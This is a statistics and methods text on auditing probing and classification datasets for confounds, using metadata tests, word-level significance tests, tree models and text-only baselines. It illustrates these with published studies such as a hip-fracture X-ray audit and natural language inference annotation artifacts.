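The simplest remedy is to combine each pair of categorical columns into a new column and run the G-test on it. Ten columns make 45 pairs. However, the bias grows quickly with the number of values. Combining a column of 20 topics with a column of 10 templates gives up to 200 values, which inflates the estimate by about 0.14 bits in a dataset of 1,000 texts.

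Weak associations can also add up without any interaction. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect which steps of a reasoning chain a model needs to reach the right answer. They checked surface properties such as a step's position, its length and its number of arithmetic tokens. Each correlated only weakly with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all of them together beat chance but did much worse than the probe. A more flexible model might have done better, because a linear regression misses interactions unless someone adds columns for them.

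### Fitting trees to the whole table

Decision trees can find both kinds of combination. A tree divides the texts with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "more than 40 tokens?", and predicts the label from the share of positives in each final group, or leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree is fitted to a random sample of the texts, and each split is chosen from a random subset of the columns. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. Both methods can handle numbers and categories together, and neither assumes that longer texts are always more or less likely to be positive.

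Boosted trees should be small when the dataset has only a few hundred texts. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (2026) gives a full set of conservative settings, although its task is prediction, not auditing. It uses scikit-learn's HistGradientBoostingClassifier with 50 or 100 trees, a learning rate of 0.05, three or five leaves per tree and at least 40 rows in each leaf. It replaces missing numbers with the median of the training fold and adds a column that marks them as missing. That column is useful in an audit because one source may lack a field that the other always fills in. The settings are chosen inside the training folds.

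The number of leaves determines which combinations a tree can represent. A sum of two-leaf trees can never represent an exclusive-or, because each tree has only one split. Representing one takes trees with at least three leaves, which allow two splits. Even then, the algorithm chooses splits greedily, and no first split improves the prediction in a perfectly balanced exclusive-or, so it may never reach the second. Random folds usually disturb this balance slightly, but the pairwise G-tests are more dependable.

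A metadata column that uniquely identifies each split unit, such as a template number in folds grouped by template, has only unseen values in the test fold, so the classifier can't use it. Its single-column result is still valid. A column that restates the label should be removed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave his baselines a difficulty category with the values "well-known", "obscure" and "post-cutoff". When the task was to predict whether a question concerned events after the training cutoff, this column scored 100% by definition, so he excluded it from the comparison.

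More flexible models don't always predict the label better from metadata. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports that none of the nonlinear models fitted to prompt length alone did better than logistic regression. It is still reasonable to run both a logistic regression and a tree model. If only the tree model beats chance, the dataset probably contains an interaction or an association that changes direction.

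Once the classifier beats chance, permutation importance can help identify which columns it relies on. The researcher shuffles one column's values across the held-out texts, rescores the classifier without retraining it, and records how far the AUROC falls. In the exclusive-or example, shuffling either source or format lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.5, so each column has an importance of 0.5. The two importances add up to twice the classifier's advantage over chance, so they cannot be read as shares of that advantage.

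When two columns are correlated, such as source and generating model, the classifier can rely on one while the researcher shuffles the other, so both may look unimportant. Shuffling related columns together avoids this. A column tested alone can also look important because it stands in for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" to predict whether the model Qwen3-8B had solved a mathematics problem. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, but longer answers contain more hedging words, and after the researchers removed the part of the count that output length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474.

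Predicting the label from metadata is a classifier two-sample test, which statisticians use to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. They train a classifier to tell the samples apart and test it on held-out items. Here the samples are the metadata of the positive texts and of the negative texts. If the distributions are identical, accuracy on n balanced, independent test texts has a mean of 50% and a standard error of √(1/(4n)). With 200 test texts, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so accuracy above 55.8% is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

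The test also avoids the bias of estimating mutual information from a table of counts. Ten columns with five values each have almost ten million combinations, far too many for such a table. But if a classifier's true accuracy on new balanced texts is a, its columns must jointly contain at least 1 − h(a) bits about the label, where h is the binary entropy. An accuracy of 80% implies at least 0.278 bits, however many columns there are. Accuracy doesn't give a matching upper limit, because a classifier at 50% may be unable to use the information in the columns, as when logistic regression is fitted to a label that is the exclusive-or of two columns.

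### Hip fractures and hospital scanners

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the most thorough metadata audits, covering 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The image classifier was built much like a probe. Badgeley and colleagues passed each X-ray through a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, took 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer, compressed them to ten and fitted a logistic regression. No patient had images in both the training and the test set.

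The researchers also collected 19 other variables. Five described the patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and any recent fall), and 14 described the hospital process, including the scanner, the department, the date and whether the order was marked as a priority. Fifteen of the 19 were significantly associated with fracture by Fisher's exact test. The other four were associated with fracture on at least one scanner, which testing only the pooled data would have missed.

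The hospital-process variables known when the image was taken predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the patient variables and 0.78 for the image classifier. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve prediction. Classifiers trained on the image features also recovered much of the metadata, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and priority orders (0.79).

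The image classifier might therefore have been detecting scanners and urgent cases instead of fractures. To test this, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose comparison images without fractures in several ways. For the matched sets, they used Gower's dissimilarity, which puts numerical and categorical differences on a common scale, to measure how much two cases differed across the chosen variables. They then repeatedly took the closest unused comparison image for each fracture.

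| Comparison images | AUROC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| All test images without a fracture | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier was no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the classifier had been predicting fracture indirectly, through the associated variables. Matching on age and sex alone, the obvious choice, had almost no effect, so a researcher who stopped there would have been falsely reassured.

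The classifier may have had little chance to learn what a fracture looks like, because it trained on only 572 images with fractures, all shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on another hip-fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, trained on emergency patients in Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both randomly selected and fully matched images. That dataset had fewer variables to match on, but the model had twice as many training images, and its input was a high-resolution crop of the hip joint. With so many differences, it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

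### Metadata-only classifiers for text

The metadata-only test is less common for text, but one recent benchmark shows how much it can reveal. In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected excerpts from support conversations and labelled the AI's response as harmful, neutral or productive. A classifier given only construction fields, such as the source dataset, the origin of the label and the template family, reached a macro-F1 of 0.9946, compared with 0.22 for labelling everything harmful, the most common class. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, each of which combines the share of the class's members that are correctly identified with the share of predictions of that class that are correct. The study didn't train probes on activations, but the same audit would work just as well for a probing dataset.

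Han and colleagues then built a new dataset from 500 user contexts, each with one harmful, one neutral and one productive response. Every source contributed equal numbers of the three classes, and responses in each class averaged 62 tokens and three sentences. The task was now to separate harmful responses from the rest, and the metadata-only score was 0.4000.

That number has to be compared with its own chance level, because the task and the class balance had changed. A classifier that never predicts "harmful" has an F1 of 0.8 for the non-harmful class, which makes up two-thirds of the responses, and 0 for the harmful class, so its average is 0.4. Guessing at random in the right proportions gives 0.5. A second classifier reached 0.4829 from surface counts such as tokens, punctuation and digits. That is above 0.4 but below 0.5, so it is no evidence of a remaining confound. AUROC would have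 made this easier to see, since its chance level is 0.5 in both cases.

Probing studies more often add metadata to a text baseline than test it alone. Kazei's baselines, for example, combined text features with the subject domain and the difficulty category. His published counts are enough to test the category by itself. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the 143 well-known questions, 33.3% of the 153 obscure ones and 19.5% of the 488 post-cutoff ones. The category therefore has about 0.085 bits of mutual information with correctness, and a Cramér's V of 0.35. Predicting "correct" only for well-known questions gives 74.5% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for always predicting "incorrect".

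### When the concept affects the metadata

Whether Kazei's difficulty category is a confound depends on what the probe is for. Difficulty is part of the reason for the label, since hard questions get more wrong answers. A probe that detects only hard questions doesn't show that the model can tell which particular facts it knows, but it may be good enough for sending hard questions to a larger model.

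The hip-fracture study has the same ambiguity. A doctor who suspects a fracture may mark the order as urgent, so the priority flag could partly reflect a correct diagnosis. Matching on the flag makes the test harder, because the classifier then has to separate fractures from other cases that looked equally urgent. The AUROC of 0.52 means that the image classifier added almost nothing to the information the hospital already had, but it doesn't show that X-rays contain no sign of fracture.

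Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully automatic system could benefit from such variables, but that a radiologist who already knows them might count the same evidence twice. They simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, and got an AUROC of 0.84. A model trained on both together reached 0.86.

For each column, it helps to imagine rewriting a text so that only the concept changes. Turning a harmful prompt into a benign one wouldn't change its source collection, the model that generated it or its file format. If those columns predict the label, the association comes from how someone assembled the dataset. Topic and length are harder to judge, because removing the harm may require changing them. It is therefore better to fit one classifier to the construction columns and another to the columns that the concept could affect. The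 dataset needs fixing if the first classifier scores high. If the second does, a further test within topics or length bands can show what still predicts the label.

A cue that is causally linked to the concept may still fail in another domain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* defends answer length as a legitimate signal of correctness because harder problems in competition mathematics lead to longer answers. But when the researchers moved to another domain, length lost more accuracy than any other signal they measured in six of eight models, and was practically tied for the largest loss in the other two. Part of the link between length and correctness may also come from grading, because the grader marked a response wrong if it couldn't match it to an offered option, and those responses tended to be longer.

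Sometimes a column and the label agree so closely that their effects cannot be separated using the dataset alone. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined scores for attention heads, components of a language model, that earlier analysis had associated with biased answers. In the data used to identify the heads, response length and the fairness label predicted each other with AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.996. The researchers expected the scores to follow length and to have no relationship with the label after accounting for length. They recorded these predictions before running a new experiment, in which both predictions about the label failed. At an AUROC of 0.996, length and fairness disagreed in almost none of the original cases, so the question could only be settled with new texts.

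## Testing single words and phrases for correlation with the label

The metadata table has a column for each property the researcher thought to record, but none for individual words. A few thousand texts can contain 5,000 different words, any of which might predict the label. The usual check takes one word at a time and compares the labels of the texts that contain it with the labels of the whole dataset. It needs no trained classifier and produces a list of words that a person can read.

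### Pointwise mutual information

Most of the methods come from work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words in the hypotheses that give away the label. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

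PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm in the mutual information formula, computed for one word and one label. It equals log [p(label | word) / p(label)], so it compares how common the label is among texts containing the word with how common it is overall. A PMI of 0 means no association.

Negations such as "nobody" and "no" were correlated with contradiction, as were "sleeping" and "cat". Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers had found quick ways to write a false sentence. A sleeping person contradicts a caption about almost any activity, and many of the photos showed dogs, so a sentence about a cat would often be false. "Outdoors" and "animal" were correlated with entailment, perhaps because the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a model answer for a caption about two dogs in a field.

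PMI doesn't depend on how many texts contain the word. In a balanced dataset with two labels, a word that occurs in a single text has a PMI of 1 bit, the highest possible value. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. If that means 101 texts with one label and 100 with the other, the PMI of that word drops to 0.007 bits. The right number to add depends on the size of the dataset, though. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, but in a probing dataset of 1,000 prompts, adding 100 would push the PMI of almost every word close to zero.

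### The competency assumption and the z-statistic

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a significance test that accounts for a word's frequency. They assume that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label, which they call the competency assumption. With two labels, p(label | word) should be 0.5 for every word, even "amazing" in film reviews. Reviewers mostly use "amazing" as praise, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it could be negated, as in "hardly amazing", or used sarcastically.

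Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure with an imaginary author who draws texts from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever she draws a negative text that contains "amazing", she rejects it with probability r and draws again. On average, she keeps 50(1 − r) negative texts with the word for every 50 positive ones, so the positive share of texts with the word is 1/(2 − r), or 56% when r = 0.21. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves this share unchanged but makes the excess easier to detect, so larger datasets tend to have more words that correlate significantly with the label.

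The null hypothesis is that r = 0. If n texts contain the word and a share p̂ of them have the label, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected under the null hypothesis, 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for SNLI's three. The denominator is the standard error of a share in n independent texts. The number of texts with the label follows a binomial distribution, which is close to normal when n is large, so the normal distribution gives the p-value. The test is one-sided because throwing texts back can only push the share above p₀.

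SNLI has about 28,000 different words. Gardner and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to a 1% significance level, so a word needs a p-value below 0.01/28,000, or a z above about 4.96. A very large number of words passed. Some were extreme, like "nobody", which Chen (2024) found in contradictions 99% of the time in *No More Distractions*. But the highest z for neutral belonged to "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment to "there". A ranking by PMI would miss these words because their label shares are only slightly uneven, but they are so common that chance can't explain the difference.

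Such slight imbalances might be harmless, so Gardner and colleagues checked whether models respond to them. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to an ALBERT language model fine-tuned on SNLI. The high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a far smaller inference dataset, the effect in a RoBERTa model was only 2.2 points for entailment. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently within a sentence.

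### Significance and effect size

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 harmful prompts, 5,000 benign ones and a vocabulary of 5,000 words. At the 1% level, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.000002, or a z above 4.61. "Secretly" occurs in 200 prompts, 65% of them harmful, so its z is 0.15/(0.5/√200) = 4.24. "Someone" occurs in 2,000 prompts, 56% of them harmful, so its z is 0.06/(0.5/√2,000) = 5.37.

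| | "secretly" | "someone" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the word | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share harmful | 65% | 56% |
| PMI with "harmful" | 0.38 bits | 0.16 bits |
| z | 4.24 | 5.37 |
| Above 4.61 | no | yes |
| AUROC of the word alone | 0.506 | 0.524 |

The test flags "someone" and misses "secretly", although "secretly" is the stronger sign of harm where it occurs. As with metadata columns, significance depends on how often a word occurs as well as how strongly it predicts the label, so a high z doesn't show how much a probe could gain from the word.

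Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, measured that gain more directly. In their dataset, each item presents a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and a model has to choose the assumption that links the reason to the claim. They define three quantities for a cue word:

- Applicability is the number of items in which the word occurs in one candidate but not in the other.
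- Productivity is the share of those items in which the candidate with the word is correct.
- Coverage is the applicability divided by the total number of items.

For "not", productivity was 0.61 and coverage 0.64. A rule that picks the candidate with "not" when only one has it, and guesses otherwise, would be right 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of the time. In the test set, the productivity of "not" was only 0.52, so the rule would be right 52% of the time. The language model BERT reached 77% in its best run. Niven and Kao attribute all of its performance to cues of this kind, but much of it must have come from words and combinations other than "not".

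They confirmed their diagnosis by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. The copies gave every word in the candidates a productivity of exactly 0.5, and BERT's best accuracy fell to 53%.

In a dataset of single texts, coverage is the share of texts that contain the word, and productivity is the share of those texts that have the more common label. If the classes are balanced, the word alone has an AUROC of

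0.5 + coverage × (2 × productivity − 1).

For "someone", this is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.524, four times as far above chance as "secretly". Neither word would matter much alone, but a dataset can contain hundreds of such words, and a probe can add up their contributions.

### Choosing the threshold

Bonferroni correction may be too strict for an audit. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a study of AI-associated words in spoken English, ran dozens of tests without it because the researchers expected many real effects. With 5,000 words, though, uncorrected tests at the 1% level would produce about 50 false positives.

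Dropping rare words before testing is a better compromise. A word that occurs in n prompts, all of them harmful, has a z of √n, so a word in fewer than 22 prompts can't reach 4.61 whatever their labels are. These rare words usually make up most of the vocabulary, and testing them only raises the threshold for the others. If only 400 of the 5,000 words occur in at least 22 prompts, dropping the rest lowers the threshold to 4.06, and "secretly" exceeds it. The cut-off depends on word counts, not labels, so it doesn't bias the test if the researcher sets it in advance.

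The normal approximation is also less accurate for rare words, especially if the labels are unbalanced. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied the z-test to about 5,000 short commonsense statements, of which about 22% were plausible. They sensibly set p₀ to each label's overall share and skipped words that occurred fewer than 20 times. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, and they concluded that these words were too infrequent to affect the dataset's quality much.

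However, some of the flags may be false positives. Suppose a word occurs in 20 statements, 13 of them plausible. Its z is 4.64, just above the threshold of about 4.56 for 3,852 words, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.0000017. The exact binomial probability is about 0.000045, which is some 25 times higher and far too high to be significant. Statistics packages include an exact binomial test, and there is no reason to avoid it for a few thousand words.

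### Phrases and smoothed log-odds

A phrase can predict the label even if none of its words does. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so its z is 0, but every two-word phrase determines the label. The same exclusive-or pattern can go unnoticed in a metadata table.

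An audit should therefore also test n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words. Testing 100,000 phrases instead of 5,000 words raises the threshold only from 4.61 to 5.20. The bigger drawback is that each phrase occurs in fewer texts than its words do, so the test is less likely to detect a correlation with the label.

How a program splits texts into words also affects which correlations it finds. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation, a step that would have hidden the question marks in the earlier example of harmful questions and benign instructions. Chen blamed one of his model's errors on the word "cat", but the text contained only "catch". For an audit, it is better to keep punctuation marks as separate items and match whole words.

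Once the tests have produced a list of words and phrases, smoothed log-odds can rank them by strength. Suppose a of the A positive texts and b of the B negative texts contain the word. Then

log-odds ratio = ln [(a + 0.5) / (A − a + 0.5)] − ln [(b + 0.5) / (B − b + 0.5)].

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the result finite when a word never occurs in one of the classes. The result is 0.63 for "secretly" and 0.30 for "someone". It is 1.95 for a phrase that occurs in three harmful prompts and no benign ones, so rare phrases still rank at the top with this little smoothing. Dividing by the standard error, the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four smoothed counts, corrects for this. The scores are then 4.2 for "secretly", 6.0 for "someone" and 1.3 for the rare phrase. "Someone" scores higher here than on the z-test because this calculation also uses the prompts without the word.

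*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) uses two measures to find words that suddenly became common in abstracts. It smooths each word's frequency by adding 1 to the counts, then computes the ratio of observed to expected frequency and the difference between them. Because the ratio favours rare words and the difference favours common ones, the study keeps any word that passes the threshold for either measure.

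### Templates and pairs

The z-test assumes that the n texts are independent. Gardner and colleagues counted each appearance of a word separately, which makes this assumption less plausible because a text that repeats a word five times counts as five observations. An auditor can avoid this by counting each text at most once per word, but templates cause a more serious problem.

In the dataset with 20 templates, 50 prompts per template and one label for each template, suppose "hide" occurs only in "What is the best way to hide a ...?". It then appears in 50 prompts, all harmful, and its z is √50 = 7.07. Any other word found only in that template gets the same z. But someone chose the label once for the whole template, so the 50 prompts provide only one observation. If one instead shuffles the labels among templates, even a word that occurs in all ten harmful templates and none of the ten benign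 ones has a two-sided p-value of 2/184,756, or 0.000011. That isn't significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 words, which requires a p-value below 0.00001.

In the existing dataset, "hide" predicts the label perfectly wherever it occurs, and a probe can learn that even though the correlation isn't significant. The lack of significance means that the data can't show whether new templates by the same author would have the same imbalance. For templated data, productivity and coverage are therefore more informative than a p-value, and it helps to report how many templates contain the word.

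The z-statistic can still guide the design of templates. In *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) ran the test while they were generating Japanese inference problems about time. When a word correlated with a label, they changed the vocabulary or the templates. They also generated equal numbers of problems for each combination of template and label, so that recognising a template wouldn't reveal the answer. In the final training data, the only word above the significance line was the past-tense form いた (*ita*), which was just over it. Many words were above the line in Temporal NLI, an earlier dataset on the same subject.

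Minimal pairs cause the opposite error. Suppose "person" occurs in both prompts of 900 pairs and in only one prompt of another 200 pairs. In 180 of those 200, the prompt with "person" is the harmful one. The word is in 2,000 prompts, of which 900 + 180 = 1,080, or 54%, are harmful. Its z is 3.58, so the test doesn't flag it. The 900 pairs that share the word provide no evidence about its effect, because each always contributes one harmful and one benign prompt. Niven and Kao's definition of applicability excludes them. On the remaining 200 pairs, productivity is 90% and z is 11.3.

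### Whether every correlated word is a confound

Under the competency assumption, every correlation between a word and the label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this definition is too broad. In reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" to mean "bad". Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't affect the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein thinks dataset cleaning should focus on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label but can be replaced without changing it. Word counts can't identify these words, so someone has to apply knowledge of the subject.

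Conversely, a word can affect the label without correlating with it. Eisenstein shows this with a toy grammar in which positive sentences say that something "is great" or "isn't bad", and negative ones say that it "is bad" or "isn't great". If 10% of the sentences in each class contain "isn't", the word doesn't correlate with the label, even though removing it reverses the meaning. "Great" still correlates with the label, since 90% of the sentences containing it are positive. Removing that correlation as well would require "isn't" in half of all sentences. A larger grammar would need more such coincidences, so a dataset in which no word correlates with the label is practically impossible without artificial balancing.

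Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that artificial balancing can succeed. Balancing single words leaves two-word phrases correlated with the label, as in their four-text example, and balancing those phrases leaves longer ones correlated. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave no correlation with the label for a model to learn.

They also argue that too much balancing is undesirable, because a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data in which gifts are equally often welcome and unwelcome can't learn this default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would rather models not learn.

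The argument about defaults matters less for probing datasets than for training data, because the language model already has its defaults and a probing dataset only has to show what the model's activations contain. To find out whether the activations represent harm or just alarming vocabulary, a researcher has to break the link between the two in the dataset, even if it exists in the real world. Gardner and colleagues similarly accept that using "amazing" helps classify reviews accurately, but object to it in a test of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. The practical limits that Schwartz and Stanovsky point out still apply, so the researcher has to decide which words to balance.

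### A word that belongs partly to the concept

Suppose a dataset has 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, and "bomb" occurs in 40 prompts, 36 of which are harmful. Its z-score is 5.06, which is significant even after correcting for tests on a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The word is related to harm, but a prompt that contains it can be harmless, such as "Who invented the atomic bomb?"

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities that can describe such cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the label would lose it if another fitting word replaced the one being tested. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text without the label would gain it if the word were added. "Please" scores near zero on both, so it is irrelevant to the label. "Bomb" is often necessary, since replacing it can produce a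 harmless prompt such as "How do I build a birdhouse?", but it is rarely sufficient. To estimate the probability of necessity, a researcher could have a language model replace "bomb" in the 36 harmful prompts and then ask a person to relabel the edited prompts. Some replacements, such as "grenade", would leave the prompt harmful.

Deleting "bomb" from the prompts would therefore remove part of the concept. The word correlates with the label partly because of its meaning and partly because the dataset has too few benign questions about bombs, and only the shortage needs fixing. Adding 32 benign prompts that contain the word would bring the count to 36 in each class.

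Even when "bomb" is uncorrelated with the label, a probe may perform differently on prompts with and without it. Joshi and colleagues balanced natural language inference data for two cues: an irrelevant "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, and high word overlap between the sentences, which is often necessary for entailment. They trained RoBERTa on examples with a cue and tested it on examples without it, and vice versa. Performance hardly changed for "!!", but models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap and label were uncorrelated in training. The low-overlap examples may have required different knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. A probe's score is therefore worth reporting separately for prompts with and without "bomb".

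The 32 new prompts can also introduce new cues. If many are about bath bombs, "bath bomb" will predict the benign label. Writing the new prompts by editing harmful ones may also leave word correlations in place. Gardner and colleagues calculated, under strong independence assumptions, that edits remove these correlations only if they change the label about half the time. Their results on two edited datasets roughly matched this. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label a little under half the time, and almost all word correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited texts had about as many correlations as the originals. Turning every harmful "bomb" prompt into a benign one would also change the label every time.

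Deleting examples instead of adding them can also backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign that the label is not contradiction.

A few words, such as "bomb", can carry most of a dataset's information about the label. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) measured how much information about the label BERT can extract from a text after fine-tuning. In a popular hate-speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of that information. Those words are relevant to hate speech, but a high score on such data is weak evidence that a classifier or probe would detect hateful messages that avoid them.

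An auditor has to decide whether each flagged word is part of the concept, and it is tempting to say yes to avoid collecting more data. A similar problem arose in the study of biomedical abstracts, where researchers divided 829 flagged words into content words and style words. They sorted the list alphabetically, classified the words without seeing the year in which each had stood out, and left ambiguous ones unclassified. An auditor could likewise classify words without seeing the label each one predicts, and might well find "bomb" ambiguous.

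## Classifiers trained on the text alone

In the earlier example, "someone" occurred in 22.4% of the harmful prompts and 17.6% of the benign ones, which gave it an AUROC of 0.524. Suppose the dataset has a hundred words with these same frequencies, and they occur independently of each other. A harmful prompt then contains 22.4 of them on average and a benign prompt 17.6, with standard deviations of about 4. Classifying prompts by how many of these words they contain gives an AUROC of 0.80.

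A text baseline, which is a classifier that receives the text but no activations, measures this combined effect.

### Counting words

The usual baseline starts by counting the words and pairs of adjacent words in each text. Raw counts favour common words such as "the", so most researchers use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In the scikit-learn library, the factor is

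idf(word) = 1 + ln [(1 + N) / (1 + n)],

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. If "how" occurs in 600 of 1,000 prompts and "bomb" in 40, their factors are 1.51 and 4.20, so one "bomb" counts for nearly as much as three occurrences of "how". The software then rescales each text's values so that their squares add up to 1. This keeps long texts from dominating, but it also hides most of the information about length.

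Logistic regression then learns one weight for each word or word pair. Many linear probes are also logistic regressions, so the baseline and the probe can use the same kind of classifier on different inputs.

Naive Bayes is a simpler alternative, which Wang and colleagues compared with their harmful-prompt probes. It sets each word's weight to ln [p(word | positive) / p(word | negative)], estimated from smoothed counts. This often works well with a few hundred texts, but it treats words as independent. If "best way to" is three times as common in harmful prompts as in benign ones, and its three words occur nowhere else, each word triples the odds of harm, so the phrase multiplies them by 27 instead of 3. Logistic regression avoids this by dividing the weight among the three words.

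### Character sequences and surface statistics

By default, scikit-learn's word counter lowercases text and discards punctuation and one-letter words, so it would miss both the question mark and the word "I".

A classifier trained on character n-grams can find these cues. It counts every sequence of, for example, three to five characters, so "hide?" contributes "hid", "ide", "de?" and the longer sequences. To keep capital letters, the researcher has to switch off scikit-learn's conversion to lower case. The library also replaces runs of whitespace with a single space, which removes the blank lines between paragraphs, so the researcher has to count line breaks separately to detect whether one class has more paragraphs than the other.

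Surface statistics are a third kind of input. Kazei's study of wrong answers and refusals used eight: the number of characters, words, capitalised words, digits and commas, whether the question mentioned a year, which year it was, and whether the text ended with a question mark. A logistic regression on these numbers identified questions about events after the model's training cutoff with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for TF-IDF. The numerical year may have helped, because a classifier can learn "later than 2023" and apply it to a year absent from its training data, whereas TF-IDF treats "2025" and "2026" as unrelated words.

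| Input | Cues it detects | Cues it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | Topic, vocabulary, short stock phrases | Punctuation, capital letters, length |
| Character sequences | Punctuation, spelling, word endings, formatting | Length, combinations of distant words |
| Surface statistics | Length, style, numerical values | Particular words and phrases |

### Tuning the classifier and reading its weights

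The default settings can leave a text baseline badly undertrained. Suppose a word occurs in four training prompts, all harmful, with a TF-IDF value of 0.3 in each, and the other words in those prompts carry no information. Logistic regression with the usual penalty chooses the weight w that minimises

½w² + C × 4 × ln(1 + e^(−0.3w)),

where a larger C means a weaker penalty. With scikit-learn's default of C = 1, the word raises the predicted probability of harm only from 50% to 54%. With C = 100, it raises it to 93%. The larger value isn't always better, since four harmful prompts might be a coincidence, so the data should determine C.

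For each test fold, the researcher divides the training texts into grouped inner folds, tries several values of C (such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100), and keeps the one with the best score. The researcher can use the same inner folds to choose between logistic regression and naive Bayes, and between words and character sequences, but must not use the test fold for any of these choices.

The test fold's labels must not influence which words the classifier uses. Limiting the vocabulary to words that the significance tests flagged would break this rule, because those tests used the labels of every text, including those in the test fold. Even with random labels, such a classifier would usually score above chance. Minimal pairs should also stay in the same fold, because splitting them can push the score below chance.

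After cross-validation, the researcher can refit the classifier on the whole dataset and list the 30 largest positive and 30 largest negative weights. Words that always occur together share their weight, so an important phrase may be far down the list. Character sequences are harder to read, since "How do I" appears as fragments such as "ow d" and "w do". Reading the texts that the classifier scores highest helps with both problems.

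Deleting the listed terms and retraining shows how concentrated the signal is. If AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a few terms account for most of the signal, and it may be possible to balance them across the classes. If AUROC falls only to 0.88, the difference between classes probably extends across the vocabulary, as happens when the classes come from different sources or cover different topics.

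### Why a sentence embedding answers another question

A sentence-embedding model is a neural network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A classifier trained on these vectors also needs no activations from the probed model, so it may seem like a stronger text baseline.

However, an embedding classifier's score isn't a good measure of confounds. If a dataset's words, format and length were perfectly balanced and its prompts differed only in whether they were harmful, a word-count classifier would score about 0.5. An embedding classifier might still reach 0.9, because the embedding model learned during training to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The high score would show that another model also represents harm. That is relevant to deciding whether a safety monitor needs activations, but it isn't a reason to change the dataset.

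Nikankin and colleagues used embeddings to test how rich a representation must be to predict which reasoning steps are necessary. Probes were at least 80% accurate on activations computed with the preceding steps in context, but accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed each step alone. TF-IDF, sentence embeddings and a fine-tuned ModernBERT language model all did worse than the full-context probes, although ModernBERT improved when it also received the context.

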